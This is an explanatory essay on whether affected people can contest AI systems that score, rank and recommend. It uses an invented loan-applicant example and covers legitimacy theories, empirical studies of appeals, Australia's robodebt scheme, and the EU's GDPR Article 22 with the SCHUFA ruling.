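# Contestability and Plural Participation as Conditions for Legitimate AI Systems That Classify, Rank and Recommend

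## What does it mean to contest an AI system's decision?

An AI system and the institutions around it are contestable if affected people can challenge an output or a rule and have it changed when the challenge is good. Affected people are all those whom the output concerns, whether or not they use the system. Banks use AI systems to score loan applicants, employers use them to screen job candidates, and online platforms use them to order feeds and search results. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how far the legitimacy of such systems depends on a right to challenge them, and about whether affected people should also help write the rules. They disagree partly because "contesting a decision" can mean anything from correcting a wrong entry in a file to suing a government.

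### Scores, thresholds and rankings

A classifier assigns a case to a category. It takes the recorded facts about the case, called features, combines them into a score, and compares the score with a threshold. Take an invented bank and an invented applicant, a hotel cook who often changes employer. The bank's model starts everyone at 50 points. It adds 1 point for every $200 of monthly income and 4 for each full year in the current job, then takes off 2 for every $1,000 of card debt and 12 for each missed payment on file. The cook earns $2,400 a month, has spent one year in her current job, owes $5,000 on her cards and has one missed payment on file:

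50 + 12 + 4 − 10 − 12 = 44

The bank lends at 50 points or more, so it rejects her.

In a machine-learning system, a training procedure rather than a person sets those weights, adjusting them until the scores separate past borrowers who repaid from those who defaulted. A modern model may combine hundreds of features in ways that no short sum can express. The threshold, though, is usually a business decision. Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank $1,000 and a default costs it $4,000. If p is the probability of repayment, lending pays when p × 1,000 is greater than (1 − p) × 4,000, or when p is above 0.8. If past borrowers with 50 points repaid four times in five, the bank breaks even at 50. A bank that wanted more customers could keep the same model and lower the threshold. At any threshold, some of the people below it would have repaid.

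A ranker orders items relative to each other. A search engine scores each page for a query and sorts by the score, and a recruitment tool does the same with candidates for a vacancy. There may be no fixed passing score, and the same candidate can rank third in one group of applicants and fortieth in another. A recommender predicts what a particular person will click, watch or like, usually from their past behaviour and that of people with similar histories, and shows the items with the highest predictions. A musician whose songs drop out of the recommendations is also affected, even if she never uses the app. Most writing on contestation focuses on cases like the loan classifier, because a rejection is an identifiable decision.

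### Explanation, recourse, human review and contestation

After the rejection, the bank might tell the cook that her missed payment took 12 points off her score and her card debt took off 10. She would then know why she scored 44, but she still wouldn't have a loan. In *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) complain that most work on explaining AI stops about here, with technical accounts that lay people struggle to follow and that aren't connected to any way of changing the outcome. For similar reasons, Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan argue in *Shaping Our Tools* that contestability has advantages over transparency and explainability as a policy goal. Their case is software that advises doctors, where the person contesting the system is a professional who uses it.

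The bank might instead offer recourse, meaning advice on what to change about herself to get a different result. If she pays off $3,000 of card debt, her score rises to exactly 50. Ustun, Spangher and Liu, who helped to establish the idea in computer science in 2019, defined recourse as the ability to change a model's decision "through actionable input variables", and built a tool that lists the changes that would flip it. Lists of this kind can be useful, but they take the original decision as correct. As *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) puts the contrast, someone seeking recourse regards the decision as right, and someone contesting it regards the decision as wrong. Suppose the missed payment on the cook's file belongs to a previous tenant at her address. Without it she would have scored 56. If the bank offers only recourse, she pays $3,000 to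 get around the bank's own mistake. (The vocabulary is slippery here. Lawyers use "recourse" for the righting of a wrong, and the Australian policy paper discussed below used "recourse mechanisms" to mean avenues of appeal.)

Human review differs from contestation. A bank that checks every score between 40 and 50 may have an employee open the cook's file without her requesting the review or knowing about it. The employee may also just read her score of 44 and confirm it. In meaningful human review, a person who understands the output and has the authority to change the result examines the relevant evidence. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar point in its review of the research, that a human at the end of the chain is a poor safeguard if that person sees only what the system supplies or cannot depart from it.

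Contestation begins when a person affected by a decision claims that it is wrong and gives a ground for the claim, and somebody has to answer. Alfrink and colleagues, following a 2020 paper by Sarra, describe this as an exchange of arguments about the particular case, in which the decision-maker must explain why it made the decision as well as how. They want the exchange to be able to lead to a new decision, compensation or a reversal. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) sets a fairly low bar for starting a review, requiring the person only to show a serious possibility of error. That seems right for a layperson who cannot inspect the model, since requiring proof up front would block most good challenges before anyone looked at them.

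Scholars disagree about whether a human has to answer the person contesting a decision. Almada, a legal scholar who wrote about contestable systems in 2019, suggested that a trusted third party's algorithm could do some of the reviewing, which would let a bank keep its model secret. Sarra held that no machine could conduct the exchange, because computation yields only the "how". That argument predates language models that can argue a case in ordinary prose, and is now much less convincing. But Sarra's objection also concerns who answers for the bank's reasons and can act on them, which does not depend on how well a machine argues.

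### One decision or the rule behind it

If the cook gets the stray missed payment deleted, she has challenged one output but left the rule unchanged. She could also object to the rule itself. The model gives 4 points for each year in the current job, and she has cooked in hotels for six years under several employers. If the bank had counted years in the trade, she would have scored 64 even with the missed payment on file. If this objection is sound, it applies to everyone who changes employer often.

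Writers on contestability differ over whether the term covers both complaints. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* deliberately keeps to one layperson and one unfavourable decision, a narrow definition that makes it fairly easy to say when a contest has succeeded. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) also starts from the individual, with what it calls "a credible second look", but adds that the results should feed back into how rules are made. The broader usage is better for asking whether people can shape what a system does, because a bank could promptly correct every wrong file without ever reconsidering which factors it uses.

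It is hard to object to a rule alone. The cook cannot learn from her own rejection letter how other seasonal workers fare, so she may not know that there is a pattern. Alfrink and colleagues note that existing appeal procedures handle decisions one at a time, and they collect proposals to let groups obtain explanations together or to publish appeals so that people can compare their treatment. There is some evidence that affected people want such help. Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 21 citizens who had experience of renting out their homes, and they asked for cooperation in making sense of a decision, support in contesting it, and clarity about who was responsible.

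Australia's robodebt scheme shows that people can win appeals against individual decisions without stopping the system that makes them. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes how the government spent four years matching welfare records against tax returns and automatically sending out debt notices. The government pressed recipients to prove that they owed nothing, although the law put the burden of proof on the government. People could appeal to the administrative appeals tribunal, which overturned debts on grounds that applied to the whole scheme, but the scheme continued. The government conceded that the scheme was unlawful and agreed to refund the money only after a class action, and many people never contested their notices before then.

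### From due process to design

American administrative law distinguished decisions about individuals from general rules long before computers made either. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that people were entitled to a hearing when the city of Denver taxed them based on their individual circumstances. In 1915 it held that nobody had a right to a hearing over an across-the-board tax, because not everyone can have a direct voice in a rule that applies to everyone. Later procedures let the public take part in rulemaking.

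Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) argued that automated government systems had collapsed the separation between making rules and deciding individual cases. Software that cut off welfare benefits or barred people from flights did both at once, without the safeguards of either. Notices to the people affected were missing or uninformative, some systems kept no record of how they had reached a result, and hearing officers tended to presume that the computer was right. An expert witness might shake that presumption, but courts weigh the cost of extra procedure against its benefit, and Citron expected them to find experts too expensive. Programmers also changed policy when they translated it into code, usually without meaning to, and neither the public nor the courts could see the changes. Citron's remedy relied on careful official quality control, because she thought automation had made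 parts of the adversarial hearing ineffective.

Researchers in human-computer interaction then asked how to build systems whose decisions people can contest. In 2017 Hirsch and colleagues designed software that evaluated how psychotherapists conducted their sessions. Its users were both experts and the people being assessed, and the designers worried that an employer might use the scores as "a blunt assessment tool". They recommended testing for accuracy, making outputs traceable, showing confidence levels, training users, and monitoring for systematic faults. In 2019 Almada named this approach "contestability by design" and argued that affected people should be able to dispute modelling choices before a system goes live.

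Governments picked up the term at about the same time. Lyons and colleagues believe that Australia's ethics framework was the first to make contestability a core principle in its own right. The draft of April 2019 called for an "efficient process" by which a person could challenge "the use or output of the algorithm". The final text, the Australian Government's *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019), extended this to AI systems and to impacts on a "person, community, group or environment", but limited it to significant impacts and changed "must" to "should". Both the principles and their successor, the National Artificial Intelligence Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), are voluntary. The guidance no longer treats contestability as a separate principle and includes it in a wider practice on understanding impacts. Its instructions are more concrete, though. Organisations are to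 set up channels for challenge in proportion to the stakes and monitor complaints for systemic problems. It is unclear how many firms will do so. In a survey that the National Artificial Intelligence Centre cites, 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI, but 29% had put the relevant practices in place.

Alfrink and colleagues give the fullest account of what contestability would involve in practice. They searched research published from 2016 to 2021 and used 19 papers to build a framework of five system features and six practices for the people who build and run the system. At the cook's bank, the features would be a safeguard such as a second model, outside the bank's control, that flags disputed cases; a way for a loan officer to correct or override a score; explanations that include a justification; a channel for requesting human review; and documentation that a consumer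 group or regulator can examine even if no applicant has complained.

The practices address the same concern throughout the system's life. Before building anything, the bank would assess likely harms and make contestability a condition of accepting the system. While choosing data and features, it would let affected people argue against its choices. Ideally, the cook's point about seasonal work would come up then. The bank would gather feedback during testing, then monitor results and learn from appeals after launch. At every stage, it would train staff, educate applicants and admit outside overseers. Alfrink and colleagues want people to agree on how to settle disagreements, but do not expect everyone to agree on the design itself. They concede that many of the papers they drew on lacked empirical testing and that they had not tested their framework either, so it is best read as a well-organised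 set of proposals. The framework is not meant for split-second or extreme cases such as self-driving cars and autonomous weapons.

More recently, *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) objects that all this focuses too much on the system. Drawing on work alongside developers of AI tools for the German police, it calls for more attention to why people contest, whether an organisation's culture tolerates it, and the option of rejecting an AI system outright.

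### Who may contest, what, and before whom

Australia's 2019 draft drew more than 130 written responses. Lyons and colleagues read the 116 public ones and analysed the 65 that dealt with contestability or redress. The responses came from banks, technology companies, universities, professional bodies and individuals, whose views did not divide neatly by sector. Most came from academia and business, so the people such systems affect most severely are largely missing from the sample.

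They disagreed even about why contestability matters. Some saw it as a democratic right in itself, while the Australian Academy of Science and the Australian National University thought it mattered only insofar as it contributed to accountability. Lyons and colleagues point out that this difference has consequences, because an organisation that treats contestability as a means to something else can replace it with another means, such as publishing an explanation.

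Many submissions found "use or output" too narrow a description of what people may challenge. Microsoft wanted it to cover the whole AI system, not only the algorithm. Others wanted to include the training data, the features, the decision rules, the role of any human decision-maker and effects on groups, but admitted that individuals would struggle to make such a case. Nearly everyone accepted a threshold of significant impact, and many asked for a definition. The Consumer Policy Research Centre asked whether the consumer, the service or somebody else would decide what counts as significant.

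On the narrowest view, only the person who received a decision may challenge it. Several submissions proposed class actions, or challenges brought by government bodies and lawyers on a person's behalf, because AI systems often affect people as members of a group. Victoria's information commissioner went furthest and would have allowed challenges from people whom an algorithm might affect in future. On that view, the cook could object to the bank's treatment of seasonal workers before she applied for a loan.

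The sharpest practical disagreement was over who should hear the case. Internal review lets an organisation reverse its own decision quickly, although Adobe warned of the burden on small firms. Supporters of outside review wanted an independent ombudsman, regulator or court, though some conceded that courts are slow and expensive. The Law Council of Australia proposed that complaints against a private lender go to internal dispute resolution and then to an independent regulator, and that complaints against a public body go to internal review, then the regulator and finally a court. National Australia Bank, which could itself face such complaints, wanted the same accountability rules for human and AI decisions. It also cautioned that a human who remakes a decision may introduce bias and produce a result that nobody can reproduce.

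Lyons and colleagues were struck by how few submissions asked whether procedures built to catch human errors would suit automated ones. They also worried about relying too heavily on appeals, because the affected person has to start them. KPMG said in its submission that the burden should not fall on victims alone. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, had already seen governments use the existence of an appeals process as a reason "to resist oversight and reform".

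## Why would legitimacy require that people can challenge AI systems or help to set their rules?

A government that cites its appeals process as a reason to resist oversight assumes that the process justifies its power. Whether it does depends on what legitimacy means, and writers use the word in two senses. Power has normative legitimacy if those who hold it have the right to use it as they do. It has perceived legitimacy if the people subject to it believe they have that right. A bank could have either kind without the other. Philosophers mostly argue about normative legitimacy, while experiments can measure only perceived legitimacy.

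### Acceptance, performance and the right to decide

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that much of the writing on automated decisions confuses legitimacy with other things, which for some writers is public acceptance. Social scientists who follow Max Weber treat an institution as legitimate to the extent that people believe it is, but people can be wrong. The public thought well of Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron until news of their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt expect such mistakes to be common with automated systems, because firms keep the systems secret, the numbers look objective, and people tend to stop questioning an institution they deal with every day. They still want researchers to measure public belief, since a company that depends on public support will sometimes change its behaviour to keep it, but they deny that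 a survey can show whether the company has a right to its power.

Other writers confuse legitimacy with good performance. Stone and Mittelstadt separate three questions about power, which are who holds it, how they use it, and for what ends. Accuracy, efficiency and fairness all concern how they use it. Someone with an excellent investment record would manage an impulsive friend's money better than the friend does, but this gives the investor no right to manage it. Good results can still justify a particular use of power by someone who had no right to it. The apartheid government in South Africa was illegitimate, but it was still better that it enforced the law against murder.

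This is a problem for contestability because Stone and Mittelstadt count avenues for challenge, along with notice and consistency, among the conditions on how power is used. If they are right, even an excellent appeals process cannot give a bank the right to score the hotel cook, and that right has to come from somewhere else.

Stone and Mittelstadt think existing law already justifies many uses of AI. They assume that companies need no new justification for using software to help them hire and fire, price insurance or set loan terms, because legislatures already let them do these things. They are concerned with new power. COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, gave the company Northpointe influence over pretrial detention that had belonged to the state. It also changed what judges did, because they could now rely on a score whose workings they could not see.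 The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich sees no new problem here, because he thinks AI mostly enters systems that already coerce people and doesn't make the coercion more pervasive. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that a change in who has power over whom, or in the kind of power, needs justifying even if coercion doesn't increase.

The cook's case is borderline. If her bank replaces its loan officers with a model that its own staff built, the bank is arguably exercising the same power as before. But if it buys the model from a vendor whose engineers decided to count years with one employer and ignore years in the trade, the vendor has gained some power over her that no legislature considered.

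### From power to publicity

Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* gives the most careful argument for connecting contestability to legitimacy. He starts with power, which he defines as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. AI increases this power. Before COMPAS, no individual could influence bail decisions across many parts of the United States without going through legislatures or courts. The chief executive of its developer, Northpointe, could do so by telling the engineers to prefer one measure of fairness over another.

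Even well-meant power of this kind conflicts with freedom and with people's standing as equals. So Lazar holds that good ends are not enough, except when the goal is overwhelmingly important. The powerful also need authority, granted by the community, and must follow legitimate procedures. These procedures confine power to the minimum its purpose requires, apply rules that people know in advance, treat like cases alike, and let anyone facing an adverse decision see the evidence and mount a defence. They also include some mechanism that holds the powerful to these requirements. Contestability is part of that mechanism, and Lazar's reason for it is equality. If the cook and her fellow citizens set the bank's limits and can enforce them, they have power over the bank even though it has power over her in this decision.

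Lazar next argues for what he calls the publicity requirement, that any reasonably competent member of the community be able to determine whether the powerful are acting legitimately and with authority. His reason is that people cannot enforce a standard if they cannot tell whether anyone is meeting it. He imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 1,000 litter wardens at random, in secret, and keeps no record. The next day one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some litter. The town chose this warden, but neither the warden nor anyone else can show it, and Lazar thinks the order gives the passer-by no reason to obey.

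He also makes a stronger claim, that people are not being treated as equals if they cannot tell whether they are. That seems too strong, since two employees on the same secret salary are getting equal pay. But they can't be sure of this, and they would have no way to object if it changed. His argument depends only on the weaker point.

The requirement gives people a claim to explanation, though not quite the one most writing on AI discusses. Lazar thinks the powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only partly to the person affected by a decision. They need not explain every decision as long as they can when asked, and they may explain the system instead of the single case. A letter telling the cook that her missed payment lowered her score by 12 points would therefore do little by itself. The community needs to know which rules the bank applied, what data it used,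 whether changing an applicant's race would change the result, whether an equally good model would have decided differently, and who is responsible. In Lazar's account of robodebt, the important discovery was that the software applied an income-averaging rule it should not have used.

Most patients would choose a treatment that works better over one that doctors can explain, but Lazar argues that this preference for accuracy over explanation often doesn't carry over to other uses of AI. In medicine, researchers can test treatments in randomised trials, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. A lender, by contrast, cannot easily show that its model is right about the people it turned away, and its interests differ from theirs.

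Another objection is that explanations help people game the system. An applicant who learns that $1,000 of card debt lowers their score by 2 points can move the debt to a relative for a month. Lazar accepts that this risk sometimes outweighs the demand for explanation, but it is mainly a reason not to give applicants the explanation. The firm could still explain the system privately to the public's representatives, as armed forces do with military secrets.

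On this view, legitimate procedure requires contestability, but contestability is far from enough for legitimacy, because good procedure cannot supply authority or good ends. Lazar allows either the affected individuals or the public's representatives to do the challenging, so a regulator with real powers could do much of it.

Lazar's argument applies more strongly to some private firms than to others. Some firms act on the community's behalf, as when governments make platforms liable for pirated content that they fail to remove. The platforms' cheapest response is to remove too much, which in effect rewrites copyright law without authorisation. Lazar holds these firms to much the same standards as the state. Other firms, including most companies in a market economy, act only with the community's permission. They must be able to show that they have it, but the procedural standards may not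 apply to them. A musician whose recording a copyright filter has wrongly removed therefore has a stronger claim than the cook has against her bank, even though the cook may have more at stake.

In his 2023 Tanner lecture at Stanford, Lazar extends the analysis to search engines, social media and chatbots. He had elsewhere called such systems "automatic authorities" because they largely determine what people may know, what they may have and what their options are. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri takes up the phrase in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) describes these systems as intermediaries that monitor the relations they mediate and adjust them as they go. He wants to hold this power to the same standards of good ends, legitimate procedure and authority, not to abolish it.

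### The kindly master

Lazar's procedural standards may not apply when a firm acts only for itself, but the republican political theory in Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) covers that case. Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. One party dominates another when it can interfere in the other's choices without having to take account of that person's interests and opinions. His standard example is a slave with a kindly master. Even if the master never interferes, the slave is unfree, because everything depends on the master's goodwill. Conversely, a state that taxes and punishes people need not dominate them if they can effectively contest what it does. Pettit gives citizens two roles, as authors who make the law by voting and as editors who challenge it. Elections cannot replace the second role, because a minority may lose every vote.

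A bank may score people accurately and considerately, but if it could change its criteria tomorrow without answering to anyone, it resembles the kindly master. On this argument, contestability is necessary however good the results are, and an appeal must meet a demanding standard. If the bank decides for itself whether to hear the cook and whether to act on what it hears, she depends on its goodwill as much as before. The tribunal that heard Robodebt appeals would also fall short, since the government kept running the scheme even though it kept losing cases there.

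The argument applies directly to private firms, because masters and employers were among its original targets. But domination shrinks when people can leave, so one lender among ten has little power over applicants, while applicants are much more dominated if all ten lenders use the same score. The bank's defenders can also object that refusing a loan withholds an offer without interfering with anyone's choices. That seems right about a single lender, but much less so when someone needs credit to rent a home or start a business.

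Contestation is also not enough, because someone has to write the rule that the cook objects to, and a right to object afterwards does not show why that person gets to write it. Stone and Mittelstadt think democratic authorisation is the best available answer. They are concerned less that power limits freedom, which happens in any society, than that some people decide for others. Democracy removes that inequality if each citizen has equal influence over the decision. Stone and Mittelstadt take from the philosopher Niko Kolodny the idea that representatives must be beholden to the people, who choose them, choose their policies and can contest what they do. Contestability is therefore part of the answer to who may hold power, as well as a condition on how they use it.

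Stone and Mittelstadt are fairly conservative about what this means in practice. Insurers may sell policies because legislatures passed laws and regulators set capital requirements and banned discrimination, though no member of the public sets a premium. They would treat AI the same way, with elected and regulatory bodies setting the limits and experts making the technical choices within them. People would therefore share in setting the rules through existing institutions, and companies would not each need a citizens' panel. Stone and Mittelstadt concede that rich and poor do not have equal influence over those institutions, but reply that legitimacy comes in degrees, so a flawed democratic process is better than none. Lazar is more pessimistic about relying on legislatures because he thinks they understand little of the technology and that, for now, the platforms alone will govern much of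 online life.

### Rules on which people will go on disagreeing

Decision-makers might not need votes if they could justify their choices with reasons that everyone shares. John Rawls called these public reasons, meaning reasons that draw only on widely accepted beliefs and uncontroversial science. Reuben Binns proposed in 2018 that they could provide common ground when the people who run an algorithm disagree with the people subject to its decisions. Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that public reasons can justify enough of the choices in an AI system, because Rawls meant them for constitutional essentials such as equal basic liberties, and most of these choices are much more detailed.

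When judges use a tool that predicts reoffending, a low threshold for detention will lead them to jail more people who would never have reoffended, and a high one will lead them to release more who do. Choosing a threshold means weighing what jail does to someone's work, health and family against the harm to future victims. Reasonable people will weigh these differently, and public reason doesn't settle who is right. Stone and Mittelstadt see two exceptions: systems so central that they have become part of society's basic structure, and systems for a group that already shares an outlook, such as a profession.

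They take persistent disagreement as a reason to rely on democratic procedure. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe draws a more radical conclusion. On her agonistic view, conflict between outlooks is permanent, and any settlement favours some people and shuts out others. A healthy democracy turns enemies into adversaries, who fight each other's ideas while accepting each other's right to defend them, and it keeps every settlement open to challenge. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt has applied this view to machine learning. There is always more than one way to turn a person into data, so she would require companies and governments to explore and allow alternative ways of modelling the same person or event, so that no single model could pass for the truth about anybody. In the cook's dispute, a model that counts years with one employer and a model that counts years in the trade describe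 the same worker differently.

Agonism supports the widest right to challenge of all the positions here. That right covers the rule as well as the output, never expires, and in Hildebrandt's version binds firms as well as governments. But the bank has to use some threshold, and agonism gives it little help in choosing one or in knowing when a dispute has gone on long enough. Well-funded opponents can also prolong a dispute simply to delay a rule that would cost them money. The view works better as a reason to review rules regularly than as an account of who should make them.

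### Results, exit and ordinary law

The case against this requirement rests on the results these systems produce. Philosophers such as Richard Arneson hold that power is legitimate when it produces better results than any feasible alternative, and appeals are one of several ways to get better results. Suppose 10,000 people who would repay a loan apply to each of two banks. The first bank wrongly rejects 2,000 of them. It runs a good appeals desk, 300 people use it, and reviewers reverse 200 decisions, which leaves 1,800 wrongly rejected. The second bank spends the same amount on better data, wrongly rejects 1,500 and hears no appeals. On this view, the second bank has treated its applicants better, and it would be perverse to call it less legitimate.

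Stone and Mittelstadt would answer with the investor and the friend, and Lazar with the benevolent dictator, whom people have good reason to overthrow just because he is a dictator. Neither answer will persuade someone who thinks that scoring loans is a service and not a form of rule. A better reply to the outcome theorist appeals to outcomes. The second bank can only estimate its figure of 1,500, because the people it rejects never get the chance to repay. Challenges from rejected applicants, who know their own circumstances, are one of the few sources of evidence about that group. Still, a regulator could get similar evidence by requiring the bank to lend to a random sample of them. So if only results matter, contestability is useful but replaceable.

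Consent is another possible basis for legitimacy when people cannot challenge a system. The cook can go to a different bank, and a user can delete an app. Firms respond to losing customers without a tribunal ordering them to, and departures can put pressure on a whole policy, which a single appeal rarely does.

Stone and Mittelstadt accept that consent can legitimate power, but only if it is informed and voluntary. People often don't know that a system is judging them. Some have no alternative, such as a defendant assessed by a court's risk tool, and others have one they can't reach, such as a distant school that admits pupils without an algorithm. Poorer people have fewer alternatives, so consent fails most often for them. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent suits low-stakes uses. Lazar adds that the data one person shares lets a firm draw conclusions about others who never agreed.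 He also finds it unfair that a badly run platform gets its legitimacy from money its rival spent, since choosing the bad platform counts as consent only if a well-run one was available.

The law may also be good enough as it stands. Coglianese and Lehr argued in 2017 that American agencies can use machine learning within existing doctrines on due process, delegation and reason-giving, provided that they plan properly and keep people in charge. Stone and Mittelstadt's own assumption that lenders and employers already hold their powers lawfully could support a similar view of private firms. Writing from Australia, Huggins (2021) replies that automation has opened gaps between administrative decisions and the way courts review them, and that legal doctrine and regulation must both change if decisions are to remain contestable. Coglianese and Lehr doubt that AI calls for much new law to protect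 contestation, but they don't oppose contestation itself, since existing administrative law already lets people challenge officials.

The most damaging objection is that the people a system treats worst are often the least able to appeal, because they have the least time, confidence and knowledge of the law. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins* examined how people in the United States and India apply for public services and appeal against refusals. Participants needed to know why officials had refused them, but an explanation was not enough, because they feared the consequences of complaining or had no access to legal knowledge. If mainly confident and well-advised people appeal, even a fair appeals process can make the results less equal than they were with the original errors. If the institution's budget is fixed, funding those appeals also leaves less money for other things.

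This is a strong objection to relying on individual appeals but a much weaker one to Lazar's argument, since a regulator or an elected body can challenge a system for people who will never file a complaint. Under Pettit's requirement that contestation be effective, the objection becomes a reason to demand a right to challenge that frightened people can use. A right they cannot use leaves them dependent on others' goodwill.

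### What makes people accept a system's power

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri defines legitimacy as the widespread belief among those subject to power that the power is rightful, a definition he takes from the political theorist David Beetham. He agrees with Stone and Mittelstadt that a system can perform well and still lack legitimacy. But his definition is what they call descriptive, so his argument shows how a system can gain recognition as legitimate, even if it does not deserve that recognition.

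Abiri offers three principles. Integration means having the rules made by institutions that a community already regards as entitled to make them, such as a legislature or a regulator. His proposal for a publicly written constitution for AI models is an example. Familiarity means giving reasons in forms that people already know how to read, with plain rulebooks, stable categories and a record of changes. Contestation is the second look already mentioned. Here he relies on research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, which found that people accept even unwelcome decisions more readily when they have had a say and met with neutrality, respect and a clear explanation. Abiri wants published deadlines and reviewers with guaranteed access to the record. He would not let silence count as a refusal or give the firm any say over which cases the reviewers may hear.

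Abiri recognises that organisations can win deference with appeals, policies and review boards that change little in practice. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts, gives reasoned opinions and has improved transparency, but it depends on Meta to provide data and to act on its decisions. Even a perfect board could justify only how Meta moderates speech, not why Meta should be the one to do it. Abiri therefore sees contestation as helpful for private firms but not as a replacement for public authorship of the rules.

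Some evidence suggests that people will accept power that they cannot challenge. Fu, Xu and Zhang found in 2021 that Chinese respondents saw policies, including online censorship, as more legitimate when they had a legal form, even without guaranteed rights or independent courts. Signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. So contestability appears to help perceived legitimacy without being necessary for it. The result also supports Stone and Mittelstadt's warning, because a government can raise its standing with the public while giving people no way to hold it to the rules.

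Experiments with AI systems have given mixed results. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment that compared several ways of appealing social media moderation decisions with no appeal at all. No appeal design made people see the decisions as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. Participants' written appeals may help explain this. Besides the decision itself, they objected to the goal of moderation, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system, which an appeal over one post is unlikely to change.

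Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, found a clear effect. They told 267 people about Kim, whom a bank had refused a loan. The story varied in whether the bank explained the refusal, whether an employee checked cases in which the system had low confidence, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday. Depending on the version, Kim could not contest the decision, could contest it and add information, or could ask a different human to make a new decision. Participants rated the procedure on a seven-point scale from −3 to 3.

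Both kinds of appeal made the procedure seem fairer by about the same amount. Contestability accounted for roughly 14% of the variation that the other factors did not explain. Human oversight made no detectable difference, and the data were about seven times more likely if oversight had no effect than if it had one. Ratings of the procedure predicted overall fairness much better than ratings of the information did.

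Most of the gain from appeals, however, came from one question, whether the decision could be corrected, which is close to asking whether there was an appeal. Ratings of whether Kim had a voice in the process rose from −1.84 without an appeal to −0.81 when Kim could contest the decision and add information, but they stayed below zero in every version. Participants recognised that an appeal existed but didn't feel that it gave Kim much say. They were also judging a written story about a stranger being refused, and people may react differently when they are refused themselves.

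Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested the outcome-based view directly. If people value an appeal only because it corrects mistakes, they should value it more when a system makes more mistakes. The researchers showed 1,919 US job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems each and asked which system in each pair they would rather have judge them. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, the share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and whether they offered an explanation, a human evaluation from the start, a human re-review after rejection or an independent bias audit.

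Offering a re-review raised the chance that a respondent chose a system by 15.6 percentage points, compared with 12.9 for the option of a human from the start, 12.8 for an explanation and 6.8 for an audit. Having a human decide after AI suggestions, rather than the AI deciding alone, had a larger effect of 28.7 points, about the same as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%, which added 28.5.

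The value of an appeal did not rise with the error rate. Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to treat a change of up to 5 points across the range of error rates as negligible, and the estimate for appeals fell within a stricter limit of 3. The estimates for the human option and the audit also stayed within the 5-point limit. Human involvement was worth 28.5 points at the lowest error rate and 23.9 at the highest, so if anything its value fell as errors increased, whereas the outcome-based view predicts a rise.

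This is good evidence against the simplest version of that view as an account of what people want. It fits the idea that a right to challenge expresses respect or standing, as Tyler's research would suggest, but does not prove it. The study did not tell respondents how well the appeals worked, and they may have doubted that a system that often erred would handle appeals well. Appeals in the experiment were also free, with no forms or waiting. An outcome theorist can also fairly point out that respondents cared a great deal about accuracy.

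Wang and colleagues also had respondents rate, on a five-point scale, the legitimacy of AI hiring and their intention to apply to employers that use it. Legitimacy averaged 2.85 and intention to apply 3.24. Almost 8% doubted the legitimacy of AI hiring but intended to apply anyway. This matters for the argument from consent, because people who need a job may apply even if they think the system has no right to judge them. The researchers warn employers that the number of applications is an imperfect sign of whether applicants accept the system.

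## What rights to explanation and human review does the law give?

Job seekers who apply to an employer whose AI system they distrust still have some legal protection, but how much depends on where they live and how large a part the system played in the decision. The EU, the UK and a few American states offer different combinations of notice, reasons, human review and a chance to object. Most of these rights apply only if the system's part was large enough, and the threshold differs between jurisdictions.

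### The EU's rule on fully automated decisions

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU data protection law that took effect in 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. If the hotel cook lived in Hamburg and applied for her loan online, Article 22 would therefore protect her from a refusal in which no employee took part.

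The GDPR allows wide exceptions to its ban on significant decisions made solely by software. A company may leave such a decision to software if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. When it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. Other articles require the company to tell people that it makes such decisions and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved".

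National data protection authorities enforce these rights. They handle complaints, and can order a company to change its practice or fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. People can also go to court themselves and claim compensation.

The word "solely" was hard to apply to credit decisions because they often involve two companies. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay, and a bank then decides whether to lend. When a bank turned one applicant down, they asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and the general method but kept the weights secret, and it argued that the bank had made the decision. The bank could not have explained the score either, since it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

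In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU rejected SCHUFA's argument (case C-634/21) and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The judges reasoned that any other reading would leave a gap in which neither company owed the applicant an answer. They also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so a company without a valid exception breaks the law even if nobody objects.

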